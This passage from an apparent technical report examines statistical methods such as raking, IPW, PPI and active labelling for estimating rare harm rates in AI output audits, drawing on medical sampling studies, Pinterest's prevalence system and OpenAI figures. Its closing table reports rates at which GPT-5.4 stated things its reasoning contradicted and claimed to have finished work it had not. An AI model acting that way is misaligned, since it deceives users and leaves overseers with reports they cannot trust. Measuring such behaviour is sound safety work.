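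The records were correct for every death but much less accurate for AIDS-defining events, the serious illnesses that mark progression to AIDS. The flag for these events had 87% recall, an 11% false positive rate and 35% precision. Raking cut the variance of the coefficient for death by 88–95%. For AIDS-defining events, it cut the variance by 12–22% when the samples were designed with raking in mind. The published variances imply a cut of only 6–12% when the samples were designed for IPW.

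Those error rates imply that about 6% of the patients had an AIDS-defining event. At that prevalence, raking to the flag would remove about 26% of the variance of an estimated rate, according to the formula for a random audit. If the outcome occurred in 0.1% of cases, a flag with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of 0.8%, and raking would remove only 0.6% of the variance. Even the weaker of the clinic's two results therefore overstates how much raking would help with a rare harm.

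### Gains across studies

The table gives the reduction in variance compared with IPW. The figures for Kaposi's sarcoma and the autopsies are estimates from a single sample, while the others come from repeated sampling of fully checked data.

| Study | Patients | Checked | Outcome recorded correctly for everyone? | Variance removed by raking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV clinic, deaths | 1,595 | 200 | Yes | 88–95% |
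| HIV clinic, AIDS-defining events | 1,595 | 200 | No | 6–22% |
| Kaposi's sarcoma | 177,594 | 682 | No | Roughly 20–75% |
| Brain autopsies | 5,763 | 850 | No | Between a 3% increase and a 7% reduction |
| Wilms tumour, effect of tissue type | 3,915 | About 1,340 | Yes | 3–11% |

*Generalised Raking and Stabilised Weights for Regression Modelling in Two-Phase Samples* (Chen, Slone and colleagues, 2026) examined which people already had Kaposi's sarcoma when they enrolled in HIV care in Latin America and East Africa. Staff checked the outcome itself, the diagnosis, as experts do in an AI audit. Raking reduced the variance most for the effect of sex and least for the effect of calendar year, but it changed the conclusion about calendar year. With IPW, the estimated odds of having the cancer were multiplied by 0.96 each year (95% interval 0.86 to 1.06), so there might have been no trend. With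 raking, the factor was 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94), which indicates a decline. Nobody has checked all 177,594 charts, so we can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

The autopsy study appears in the tutorial from the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute. Its outcome was advanced Alzheimer's-type damage, which only an autopsy can measure, and the records contained no close substitute. Raking made two of the six coefficients slightly less precise. With a graded version of the outcome, raking improved precision by at most 3%. The tutorial attributes this small gain to auxiliaries that were only weakly correlated with the true influences.

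Wilms tumour is a childhood kidney cancer. The treating hospital classified each child's tumour tissue as favourable or unfavourable, and a central laboratory re-examined it. Chen and Lumley treated the laboratory's result as known only for a subsample and estimated how that result related to relapse. Raking helped only a little, even though relapse was recorded for every child and the hospital's classification was a reasonable proxy for the laboratory's.

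In the same data, raking helped most with variables that the records already contained for every child. In the tutorial's version, the central laboratory's result was available for 80% of children with an unfavourable hospital result and 8% of the others. Raking cut the estimated variance by about 31% for the effect of tissue type, but by 70–78% for the effects of age, disease stage and tumour size. These figures are rough because they come from one sample. In an AI audit, the harm label is like the laboratory result because only the audit supplies it.

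### Rare outcomes

Chen and Lumley also simulated 10,000 patients with an outcome that affected 5% of them. Everyone's outcome was known, and the records contained an error-prone version of a yes-or-no risk factor. Raking reduced the mean squared error of the risk factor's coefficient by at most 12%, and it made almost no difference with simple random samples. The sampling design mattered far more, since the mean squared error of raked estimates was 60–81% lower with the best design for IPW than with simple random sampling.

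Chen and colleagues simulated rarer outcomes, starting at about 180 cases among 10,000 people. Their sample included all the cases and an equal number of people without the disease. One risk factor was recorded for everyone. Another was recorded only for the sample, and the full records contained no proxy for it. Raking reduced the standard error for the first risk factor by 17–34%, and for the second by at most 1%.

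Both simulations relied on knowing who had the disease. An AI auditor doesn't know which outputs are harmful before the audit, so they cannot select every harmful output and an equal number of harmless ones. The auditor can oversample flagged outputs instead, but the harmful outputs that were not flagged are still rare in the rest of the log.

### Choosing which records to check

The best sample for raking depends on the part of each patient's influence that the auxiliary variables don't predict, which researchers can't calculate until they have checked some charts. Chen and Lumley therefore measured how much precision a researcher loses by designing the sample for IPW and then raking.

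One series of simulations checked 600 of 4,000 people and varied the correlation between the auxiliary and the true influence from 0.5 to 0.99. The raked estimate's mean squared error was at most 18% higher under the design for IPW than under the design for raking, and this maximum occurred at a correlation of 0.99, where the error was already very small. In the simulations where 5% of people had the outcome, the difference never exceeded 4%. The choice of design matters little when the auxiliaries are excellent, because little variance remains to reduce, or when they are poor, because the unpredicted part is then nearly the whole influence and the two designs almost coincide.

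These simulations also test the variance formula for two-phase samples. With simple random samples and correlations of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5, the formula predicts that raking will reduce the variance to 17%, 31% and 79% of the IPW variance. The simulated mean squared errors fell to 18%, 33% and 81% of the IPW values. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a judge with 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate has a correlation of only about 0.33 with harm, which is weaker than any correlation in these simulations.

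Yang and colleagues studied sampling in several waves, in which researchers choose the first wave using the unchecked records, then use the checked charts to decide where to sample next. They simulated ten settings, each with 10,000 patients and 1,000 checks. Compared with a case-control sample, four adaptive waves reduced the total variance of the raked estimates by 13–22% when the records were accurate and by 3–8% when they were not. The case-control sample was drawn all at once by a fixed rule, so the reduction could come from using waves, from a better allocation, or from both.

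Sampling in waves would help an AI auditor learn how often flags are correct, but not how much harm the judge misses. If the auditor split the earlier stratified audit of 2,000 interactions into four waves, the first wave would have about a 90% chance of containing no missed harm.

When estimating several outcomes, designing the sample for IPW can be a mistake. At the HIV clinic, raking alone made the estimate for death precise, so the best plan was to choose charts that would improve the estimate for AIDS-defining events. When Yang and colleagues chose the sample to minimise the sum of the two raked variances, that sum was 26% lower than with the corresponding design for IPW. Similarly, if a provider is auditing two harms and its judge is reliable for one but poor for the other, it should choose more of its labels to improve the estimate for the second.

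### Auxiliaries built by imputation

Standard raking for a regression coefficient often starts by predicting each patient's missing value. Multiple imputation instead draws many plausible values to reflect the uncertainty in the prediction. Han, Shaw and Lumley (2019), in *Combining Multiple Imputation with Raking of Weights*, calculated every patient's influence in 100 imputed datasets and raked to the averages.

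In simulations with 5,000 people and about 750 checks, this reduced the root mean squared error from 0.038 to 0.034 when the records contained the true value plus random noise. When the noise was proportional to the value, the error fell only from 0.030 to 0.029. In the Wilms tumour data, the error for tissue type fell from 0.129 to 0.124. Standard raking is therefore often nearly as good. The Kaiser Permanente tutorial found that even the prediction step was unnecessary for Wilms tumour, because using the hospital's classification directly gave almost the same precision.

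Han and colleagues expect multiple imputation to help more when a patient's influence is a strongly nonlinear function of the missing value. For a harm rate, averaging many imputed labels would only reproduce the predicted probability of harm, so a provider could skip imputation and rake to that probability directly.

Their results also show why a provider should not count imputed labels as if they were real. In the simulation with proportional noise, analysing the imputed values directly gave an error of 0.094–0.099, nearly all of it bias, because the imputation model was wrong. Using the same model's imputations only as auxiliary variables for raking gave an error of 0.029.

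Checking the model first may not prevent this kind of bias. In the simulation with simple random noise, maximum likelihood had half the error of raking when the regression model was correct. When the model was slightly wrong, the error was 0.058 for maximum likelihood and 0.036 for raking. A goodness-of-fit test detected the problem in only 9% of samples.

### Stabilised weights

Chen and colleagues tried to improve raking further by removing unnecessary variation from the design weights. If a regression correctly describes how the average outcome depends on its covariates, multiplying the weights by any function of those covariates does not bias the coefficients. For example, if researchers sample one region much more lightly than another, patients there receive large weights even though the regression already accounts for region. Stabilising the weights shrinks such differences, and raking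 then adjusts the stabilised weights.

In the Kaposi's sarcoma study, stabilising by region narrowed the interval for the regional difference by 4.1% and the interval for earlier HIV treatment by 6.6% compared with raking alone, but barely changed most of the others. In simulations, stabilising helped little when the sample was well designed. In one setting with weak effects, it raised the standard error of a coefficient from 0.012 to 0.016.

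This method is unsuitable for estimating an overall harm rate. In the first worked example, stabilising the weights by topic would make them equal and change the estimated harm rate from 0.15% to 0.35%, the misleading raw share. The method could still help with a regression that compares harm between topics or types of user.

### Coefficients and harm rates

The Kaposi's sarcoma result seems the most encouraging for AI, because the outcome needed checking and raking still removed much of the variance. But the gain depended on estimating coefficients. The researchers had already stratified patients by whether the record showed the cancer. Patients with a recorded diagnosis all had the same recorded outcome but differed in sex and age, so their estimated influence on the coefficient for sex also differed, and raking could use those differences.

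Raking to the flag does not improve an estimate of the overall harm rate if the audit is already stratified by that flag. A provider might see gains like those in the Kaposi's sarcoma study when testing whether harm is more common in long conversations than in short ones, if its audit contains enough harmful cases.

Medical researchers also check records in stages. *Pregnancies among women living with HIV using contraceptives and antiretroviral therapy*, a study from western Kenya, began with electronic records. Researchers reviewed the charts of some women, then interviewed some of these women by phone. Each interviewed woman's initial weight was one divided by the product of her chances of selection at the two stages. The researchers then raked the weights using a regression fitted to the unchecked records. Similarly, a provider could have general reviewers read a large sample and send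 part of it to specialists. The reviewers' labels would be a better auxiliary than the judge's flags if the reviewers caught much of the harm that the judge missed.

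## Experiments on data where the truth is known

Some of the medical researchers could check their estimates because staff had read every chart. Machine-learning researchers test their estimators in the same way. They take a dataset in which every item has a trusted label and give each method only as many labels as an audit would collect. They repeat this simulated audit hundreds or thousands of times, then compare how wide each method's intervals are and how often they contain the true rate. This check isn't possible in a live audit because nobody knows the true harm rate.

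The experiments below test methods related to raking, but not raking itself. These methods include PPI, Rogan–Gladen and using predictions to decide what to label. Most of the experiments study outcomes far more common than one in a thousand, and the few tests with rare outcomes gave much worse results.

### Letting predictions choose the labels

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on eight datasets. The paper's own method, Pro-Active Inference (PAI), labels one item at a time and updates its prediction model before picking the next. PAI spreads half of the selection probability evenly over the unlabelled items and divides the other half in proportion to the model's uncertainty about each item, 2 × min(c, 1 − c), where c is the predicted probability. The uncertainty is 1 when c is 0.5 and 0.002 when c is 0.001.

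Each pick produces an estimate of the overall rate:

estimate = (1/N) × [sum of known labels + sum of predictions for all other items + (y − c)/q].

Here N is the number of items, y and c are the label and prediction for the item just picked, and q is its chance of being picked in that round. The last term estimates the total error in the predictions. PAI's final estimate is the average over all rounds. Wu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any number of labels, even if the predictions are poor.

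Two of the other methods also use predictions to choose which items to label. Sequential active inference (SAI) goes through the items in a fixed order, labels uncertain ones more often, and cannot return to an item it has skipped. Prediction-powered active testing (PPAT) picks from the whole pool as PAI does, but in these experiments it kept the original predictions for its correction and tuned their weight. PPI and uniform sampling gave every item the same chance of selection, and uniform sampling did not use the predictions.

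Wu and colleagues labelled between 2.5% and 25% of each dataset. They repeated each audit 1,000 times, except on the two sets of test questions, where they repeated it 100 times for each of about 2,200 language models. The last two columns show whether PAI was more precise than the simpler methods.

| Dataset | Items | Outcome | Beat uniform sampling? | Beat PPI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
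| Incomes in Puerto Rico | 9,071 people | Income above $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Protein structure | 10,802 residues | In a disordered region | Yes | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro test | 12,032 questions | Model answered correctly | Yes | Yes |
| Five other language-model tests | 9,574 questions | Model answered correctly | Yes | Yes |
| Malware | 67,218 programs | Malicious | Yes | No |
| HIV drug screening | 20,560 compounds | Active against HIV | No | No |
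| Pew survey on scams | 4,273 adults | Lost money to a scam | No | No |
| Card fraud | 142,404 transactions | Fraudulent | Not compared | Not compared |

All five methods had coverage close to 95% on the first seven datasets. Wu and colleagues measured precision on these datasets by effective sample size, the number of labels that uniform sampling would need for an interval of the same width. If a method's effective sample size is 1.5 times its actual number of labels, it needs a third fewer labels than uniform sampling.

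Their version of uniform sampling is a weak baseline when the outcome is common. It labels each item independently with the same probability, then divides the number of positive labels by the planned number of labels instead of the actual number. For an outcome with rate θ and n labels, this estimate has a variance of about θ/n, whereas the ordinary share of positives has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n. At a rate of 50%, switching to the ordinary share would therefore double the effective sample size without using any predictions. Raking the weights only to the total number of items in the dataset would give the same improvement. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the two estimates are almost equally precise.

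PAI's losses to PPI came mostly from updating the model during the audit. On the malware, HIV and Pew data, the first update made the predictions worse on average. When Wu and colleagues kept the original model throughout, PAI beat PPI on all three. On the income data and the language-model tests, the updates improved the predictions, and PAI lost its advantage without them. Retraining a judge on each new label could also improve or worsen its predictions, and a provider could use labels from earlier weeks to find out which is more likely.

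PAI was more precise than SAI at every budget on five of the seven datasets, partly because SAI labels a random number of items. If most prediction errors have the same sign, labelling a few more items than planned pushes SAI's estimate in that direction. Wu and colleagues analysed an ideal case in which both methods select items in proportion to the true size of their prediction errors. In that case, when the labels are few compared with the errors, SAI's variance is about 1/(1 − b²) times PAI's, where b is the sum of the errors divided by the sum of their absolute values.

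That ratio can be large for a rare harm, because nearly all of a judge's errors are false alarms. The judge in the earlier calculations, with 4,995 false alarms and 200 missed harms, has a b² of 0.85, which gives SAI almost seven times the variance. No real audit could select items this way, because the auditor would have to know the judge's errors in advance, but the result is still a good reason to fix the number of labels before starting.

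### The fraud data

The card transactions come closest to an audit for rare harm. Only 223 of the 142,404 were fraudulent, or about 0.16%. The smallest budget, 2.5%, paid for about 3,560 labels, and a uniform sample of that size contains 5.6 frauds on average. At that budget, the three methods that let predictions choose the labels had very poor coverage:

| Method | Do predictions choose the labels? | Coverage of 95% intervals |
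| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform sampling | No | 92.1% |
| PPI | No | 92.1% |
| SAI | Yes | 82.0% |
| PAI | Yes | 64.6% |
| PPAT | Yes | 63.4% |

The small number of frauds is enough to explain the result for uniform sampling. The binomial distribution predicts coverage of about 91.5%, and nearly all the intervals that miss the true value come from samples with two frauds or fewer. The much lower coverage of the active methods needs another explanation.

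Wu and colleagues suspect that coverage was low because of frauds that the model confidently classed as legitimate. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so the active methods were unlikely to select them for labeling. A sample that misses all 39 gives an estimate that is too low. Its interval is also too narrow, because the sample contains none of these errors. The stratified audit in the earlier calculations had coverage of only about 73% for the same reason.

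A rough calculation for PAI suggests that this could account for much of the problem. PAI spreads half of its selection probability evenly, and a fraud that the model scores near zero gets almost none of the other half. Its chance of being labelled is therefore about 1.25% instead of 2.5%. If all 39 frauds had that chance, about 61% of PAI's audits would miss every one of them, compared with 37% of uniform samples. The PAI audits that missed all 39 would estimate about 184 frauds on average, and finding one would add about 80 to the estimate. Some of the 39 probably had a better chance than 1.25%, because a score just below 1% may still be high for a card transaction.

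Wu and colleagues did not test their explanation or try a remedy on the fraud data. Their variance formula already included a correction for small samples, but that correction depends on the errors found in the sample, so it adds little when the sample contains none of the costly ones. They published no coverage figures for larger budgets. By the rough calculation above, fewer than 1% of PAI's audits would miss all 39 frauds at the 25% budget, but that budget requires about 35,600 labels.

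Raking could not repair such a sample, because it can only change the weights of labelled transactions. In the logs, a missed fraud with a low score looks like an ordinary legitimate transaction, so the weighted totals could match the logs exactly even if the sample contained none of the 39. A provider that uses predictions to choose its labels should therefore reserve a substantial number of labels for interactions that the judge rates as safe.

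### Putting limits on the judge's errors

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, tried to make estimates from a small audit more precise by limiting how bad the judge could plausibly be. Their method chooses the failure rate, recall and false positive rate that together make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable. Without limits, this maximum likelihood estimate has the same large-sample variance as PPI++. They therefore restrict recall and the false positive rate to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels, which narrow as more labels are collected. Limits that exclude the true values introduce some bias, which Shen and colleagues accept in exchange for lower variance.

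The experiments tested the method on unsafe outputs from the language model Alpaca-7B and on the mistakes of small language models that classified toxic comments. Each main experiment used 1,000 simulated audits. The limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Dividing the data into three groups by the judge's confidence, with separate limits for each group, increased the reduction to about 23% for toxic comments and just over 30% for unsafe outputs. The gains were largest when there were few labels. The main simulations with artificial data used failure rates between 40% and 60%.

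The method did badly in a simulation with a failure rate of 1%, even though the judge had 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. With 100 human labels and 10,000 outputs scored only by the judge, the average estimate was 1.84%. The root mean squared error was 7.7 percentage points, compared with about one point for an estimate from the 100 labels alone. A few very large overestimates could explain both the high average and the large error. If a dozen of the 1,000 simulated audits had overestimated the rate by 70 points and the rest had been accurate, the average and the error would be about the same.

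Results were much better at a failure rate of 2%, where the error with 100 labels was about 1.2 points, slightly less than the 1.4 points expected from the labels alone. Shen and colleagues warn that the human-labeled sample may contain too few failures to estimate the judge's error rates precisely. At a failure rate of 1%, 37% of samples of 100 contain no failures, so they provide no information about recall.

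Their theory also shows that a small error in the assumed false positive rate causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed recall, where θ is the failure rate. When 0.1% of outputs are harmful, that is 999 times as much. A provider that borrowed the judge's error rates from a test set would therefore need an extremely accurate estimate of the false positive rate.

### Direct audits and judge-assisted audits

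*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares two ways of using human labels to estimate a model's accuracy. An auditor can estimate it directly from the labelled answers, or use the labels to measure a judge's error rates and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. The data were 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, all with known answers.

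For direct auditing, the experiment divided GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers into groups by the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits for each design. The model was wrong on 19.5% of the questions. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points when each group received labels in proportion to its size. Neyman's allocation, calculated from the true answers, reduced this only to 2.41 points. Giving every group the same number of labels raised it to 4.56 points, above the 2.8 points expected from a plain random sample. Most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so equal allocation assigned too many labels to the small ones.

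The judge-assisted method, which uses labels to measure the judge's errors, rarely needed fewer labels than a plain random audit. Eight models judged one another's answers on each test, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The method saved labels in six pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, where the random audit needed 1.45 times as many labels as the judge-assisted method. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, the judge-assisted method needed four times as many labels as the random audit, although 84% of the judge's verdicts were right.

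Those comparisons favour the judge because they assume unlimited free verdicts, and correct and incorrect answers for measuring its errors that cost nothing extra to find. Once the comparison included the price of the verdicts, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. For a rare harm, finding the examples would be the larger expense. At a harm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 random outputs to find 100 harmful ones.

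The poor results do not apply to PPI++ or raking, which use the same verdicts differently. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of incorrect ones, and 70% of its verdicts were right. Those figures imply that about 41% of the answers it judged were correct. For a model that answers 41% correctly, Rogan–Gladen would need about four times as many labels as a random audit. In a large random audit, PPI++ or raking to the number of accepted answers would need about 20% fewer labels than the audit alone. Errors were common throughout the study, however, and the same judge would help far less in estimating the rate of a rare error.

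### Intervals that include the judge's uncertainty

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested 13 estimators on answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five versions of a chatbot, including one designed to be unhelpful, answered every prompt. GPT-5 scored all the answers for quality, and the experiment treated its scores as the truth. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5. The results therefore show how well the estimators recover GPT-5's scores, not those of human experts.

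Their preferred method fits a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected GPT-5 scores, using only the sampled answers that GPT-5 scored. It averages the converted scores over all the answers and adds the average error in the scored sample. This estimator has the same form as PPI, with the fitted curve supplying the predictions.

The intervals were reliable only when they allowed for uncertainty in the curve. Intervals from the judge's raw scores never contained the true average in 50 repetitions. Intervals from the fitted curve contained it only 15–52% of the time when the formula treated the curve as known, and 70–89% of the time when the curve was refitted with one part of the scored sample left out at a time. The best method was the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and refits the curve each time. With the correction for average error, its intervals contained the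 true average 93–99% of the time, even when GPT-5 had scored only a dozen or so answers.

A dozen labels can be enough here because each is a quality score between 0 and 1. A dozen yes-or-no labels for a rare harm would almost always all be zero. Resampling them would produce only zeros, so the bootstrap interval would have no width and wouldn't reflect uncertainty about kinds of error missing from the sample.

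A curve fitted to one version of a chatbot can also be wrong for another. Landesberg and Narayan fitted one to the base version and checked it on the other four. It passed for three, but overestimated the quality of the unhelpful version by 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1. They recommend checking a curve against 50 to 200 labels from each new version before reusing it. A sample that small would usually contain no cases of a rare harm.

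In a separate experiment, Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, where the outcome was whether people preferred the first answer. They did in 50.5% of pairs. With the same number of labels, Landesberg and Narayan's method had a root mean squared error of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for Rogan–Gladen, and its intervals were about a ninth as wide. Both methods' intervals had coverage of at least 95%.

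The ranking changed when the labelled pairs did not represent the rest. The curve-based estimate was 14 points too low when the first answer won in 30% of the labelled pairs, and 14 points too high when it won in 70%. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below one point. A random audit of the log avoids this problem.

### Well-behaved weights can still give poor estimates

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate new versions of the chatbot using only answers logged from the base version. They gave each logged answer a weight equal to its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the base version. For the three versions that differed from the base, a few very large weights dominated, and the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual number of answers. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size to more than 80%.

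The smoothed weights still ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Landesberg and Narayan say this happened because the calculated probabilities were unreliable and the log contained too few answers of the kind that the new versions usually gave. Only 19–49% of the logged answers fell within the range that covered 90% of a new version's own answers.

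The same could happen if a provider raked last month's labels to this month's totals after releasing a new version. The weights might all be moderate and the totals match, but no set of weights can represent a kind of harmful output that the old version never produced, so the provider needs some labels from the new version.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also reweights outputs sampled from another model, but it estimates the chance that a model gives a rare harmful response to a fixed prompt. The harm rate in real traffic is different because it also depends on what users ask and how often.

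### What a test of raking would compare

A direct test would apply IPW, PPI++, GREG and raking to the same simulated audits of AI outputs. With a random audit and a single yes-or-no flag, PPI++, GREG and raking give the same estimate, so the test would need graded scores or several overlapping auxiliaries, such as language, user reports and flags from two judges. It should include random audits and audits stratified by a judge's flag, since raking to a flag adds nothing once the audit is stratified by it.

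The test should also cover a range of harm rates, perhaps from 1% down to 0.01%. Besides coverage and interval width, it should record the largest weight and how often raking has no solution. With 1,000 simulated audits per setting, the margin of error on a coverage of 95% would be about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect failures like those in the fraud data.

The main obstacle is finding enough labelled outputs. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a dataset with 1,000 harmful cases needs about a million labels. Because the purpose is to test the statistics rather than the labels, researchers could treat an expensive model's labels as the truth, as Landesberg and Narayan did. The fraud data could serve for a first trial, since they contain 223 positive cases and record 30 variables for every transaction.

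The choice of confidence interval would matter as much as the choice of weights. When an audit contains no harmful outputs, the textbook interval fails for IPW, GREG and raking, so a useful test would pair each estimate with an interval designed for small counts.

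## Measurement on live platforms and chatbots

Pinterest runs a daily audit with most of what raking requires: complete logs, a risk score for nearly every item, and a sample with known selection probabilities. OpenAI has published rates of harmful output for ChatGPT, but they come directly from automated graders. Neither company has described raking its weights to match the totals of a judge's scores.

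### Pinterest's daily estimate

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run for over a year. It estimates the share of a day's impressions (views) that went to content violating a given policy, so each item counts in proportion to its views. The population is every item with at least one impression that day, which can be tens of millions.

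Each item gets a sampling weight,

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of impressions and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, and an item with no score receives a stand-in such as the day's median. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly impressions and scores affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so the chance of selection is proportional to impressions times score.

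The software draws the sample in a single pass through the log. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U)/w, then keeps the items with the smallest results. A language model labels each sampled item using a policy description that specialists have reviewed. Before launching a new measurement, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and people keep checking a random subsample after launch.

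Write p for an item's weight divided by the sum of all weights, and Y for its label (1 if it violates the policy, 0 if not). The estimate is a ratio of two weighted sums over the sample:

estimated rate = Σ(C × Y/p) / Σ(C/p).

With Pinterest's settings, C/p is proportional to 1/s, apart from the tiny ε. A violating item scored 0.02 therefore adds 45 times as much to the top sum as one scored 0.9.

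The sum in the denominator estimates the total number of impressions, which Pinterest knows from its logs. Dividing by this sum has the same effect as rescaling all the weights to match the known total, so the system already calibrates to one total.

For the confidence interval, Dobi and colleagues calculate a residual for each sampled item, C × (Y − estimated rate)/p. The standard error is the standard deviation of these residuals, divided by the square root of the sample size and by the estimated number of impressions. They form the usual 95% interval from it. They also resample the day's items to check whether a few heavily weighted ones dominate the result.

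Pinterest typically uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, far more than a human audit could supply. This lets it detect week-to-week changes of 5–6.5%. By its planning formula, detecting a 6% change requires daily intervals of about ±8% of the rate. A simple random sample would need about 620 violating items to be that precise, which means about 620,000 labels a day at a violation rate of 0.1%.

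### What the scores add, and what raking could add

When Pinterest sampled items by score as well as impressions, the share of violating items in its sample rose by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. The gain in precision is harder to judge, because the extra violations mostly have high scores and small weights. Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues measured interval widths in a simulation with 300,000 items, a 0.5% violation rate and 10,000 labels.

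Moving from γ = 0, which ignores the score, to γ = 1 narrowed the intervals by about 46%, roughly the same effect as having 3.4 times as many labels. Setting γ to 2 narrowed them by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the intervals were 2.9 times wider than at γ = 1. The few low-scoring items in that sample had very large weights, which reduced the effective sample size to about 1% of the labels. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

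The estimate can remain unbiased even if the score becomes less accurate. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the simulated score, the intervals became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate.

Raking could use the same scores again after the sample is drawn. Matching the total score would add little, because sampling in proportion to impressions times score already fixes that total before the weights are rescaled. Based on the score distributions in the simulation, matching both the total score and the number of impressions would reduce the variance by about 6%.

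Matching the number of impressions in each of ten score bands would cut it by more than half. In the simulated population, about 72% of items with a score of 0.8 violate the policy, compared with 0.5% of items with a score of 0.5. When items are sampled in proportion to their score, an item in the first group is only 1.6 times as likely to be sampled as one in the second. Raking to the bands lets the estimate use the much steeper relationship between score and violation rate. Real scores for a rare harm probably separate violations less sharply, so the gain would probably be smaller.

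Pinterest could also rake to impressions by country, content age and part of the site. That would reduce chance imbalances in its breakdowns by those variables, even where it did little to improve the estimate of the overall rate.

### Reusing labels in A/B tests

Pinterest also wants to know whether a product change exposes people to more of a given kind of content. It tests each change by showing it to one group of users, called an arm, and comparing that group with a control arm. Labelling a fresh sample for every arm would cost too much. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper surrogate measure that is used for about 250 arms a day.

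The method divides items into buckets by score and estimates the violation rate in each bucket from the platform's daily labelled sample. For each arm, it then calculates

estimated rate = Σ (arm's share of impressions in bucket) × (platform-wide rate in bucket).

The arm's shares come from complete logs, so the calculation needs no new labels. But it assumes that a given score means the same thing in every arm.

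This resembles raking to score buckets but gains no precision for the platform as a whole. Xu and colleagues estimate each bucket's rate by dividing its weighted violations by its logged impressions. Multiplying each rate by the bucket's share of logged impressions cancels that division, so the platform-wide estimate is the plain weighted one. To gain precision, they would have to divide instead by the bucket's impressions as estimated from the sample, as raking to the bucket totals does.

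In about 300 checks against direct estimates from language-model labels, the surrogate's 95% interval contained the direct estimate 92% of the time and overlapped the direct estimate's own interval 96% of the time. Overlap is a lenient test, since two valid, independent 95% intervals of similar width should overlap about 99% of the time.

The surrogate overestimated the effect of a content filter. Direct labelling showed that the filter reduced one category from 3.61% to 2.91% of impressions, while the surrogate estimated a fall from 3.81% to 2.78%. For a second category, the surrogate's estimated reduction was again about one and a half times the direct one. The filter may have removed high-scoring items that the recommendation system then replaced with similar content that scored low. The platform-wide rates for low-scoring buckets would then be too low for the filtered arm. An AI provider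 that trained a new model to avoid its judge's flags could overestimate the improvement in the same way.

For smaller effects, Xu and colleagues count the days on which one arm's estimate exceeds the other's. In one experiment, direct labels gave rates of 3.83% and 3.67%, a difference that chance could explain. The surrogate showed a similar reduction of 0.16 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.001. But this test treats days as independent, and the same users stay in each arm, so a chance difference between the two groups could have the same sign every day. Encouragingly, the test found no effect in an experiment where Pinterest expected none, but one experiment is too few to show how often the test gives false alarms.

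### User distress and harmful output at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress:

| Possible sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

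The categories overlap, so the rows should not be added. The suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement have large effects on estimates of events this rare.

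These rates measure user distress, not harmful replies. A message can show clear signs of psychosis and receive a good reply. If one in twenty replies to messages with suicidal signs were harmful, those harmful replies would make up 0.0025% of all replies, a twentieth of the rate in the table. ChatGPT could also respond harmfully to someone who showed no sign of distress.

OpenAI estimated that an update made responses that fell short of its standards 65–80% less common in these areas, but it did not publish the absolute rates. Readers cannot estimate those rates from the roughly 1,800 responses that clinicians reviewed, because OpenAI chose especially difficult conversations. Many figures in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, have the same problem. OpenAI says that the results in the GPT-5.5 card come from offline evaluations unless it indicates otherwise.

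Williams and colleagues provide actual rates of harmful or dishonest output. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, using GPT-5 Thinking to grade the final reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some of the rates for GPT-5.4 were:

| Behaviour | Replies per 100,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Presenting information as true while its reasoning indicates otherwise | 322.3 |
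| Claiming to have completed work that it had not | 259.1 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 63.4 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 |

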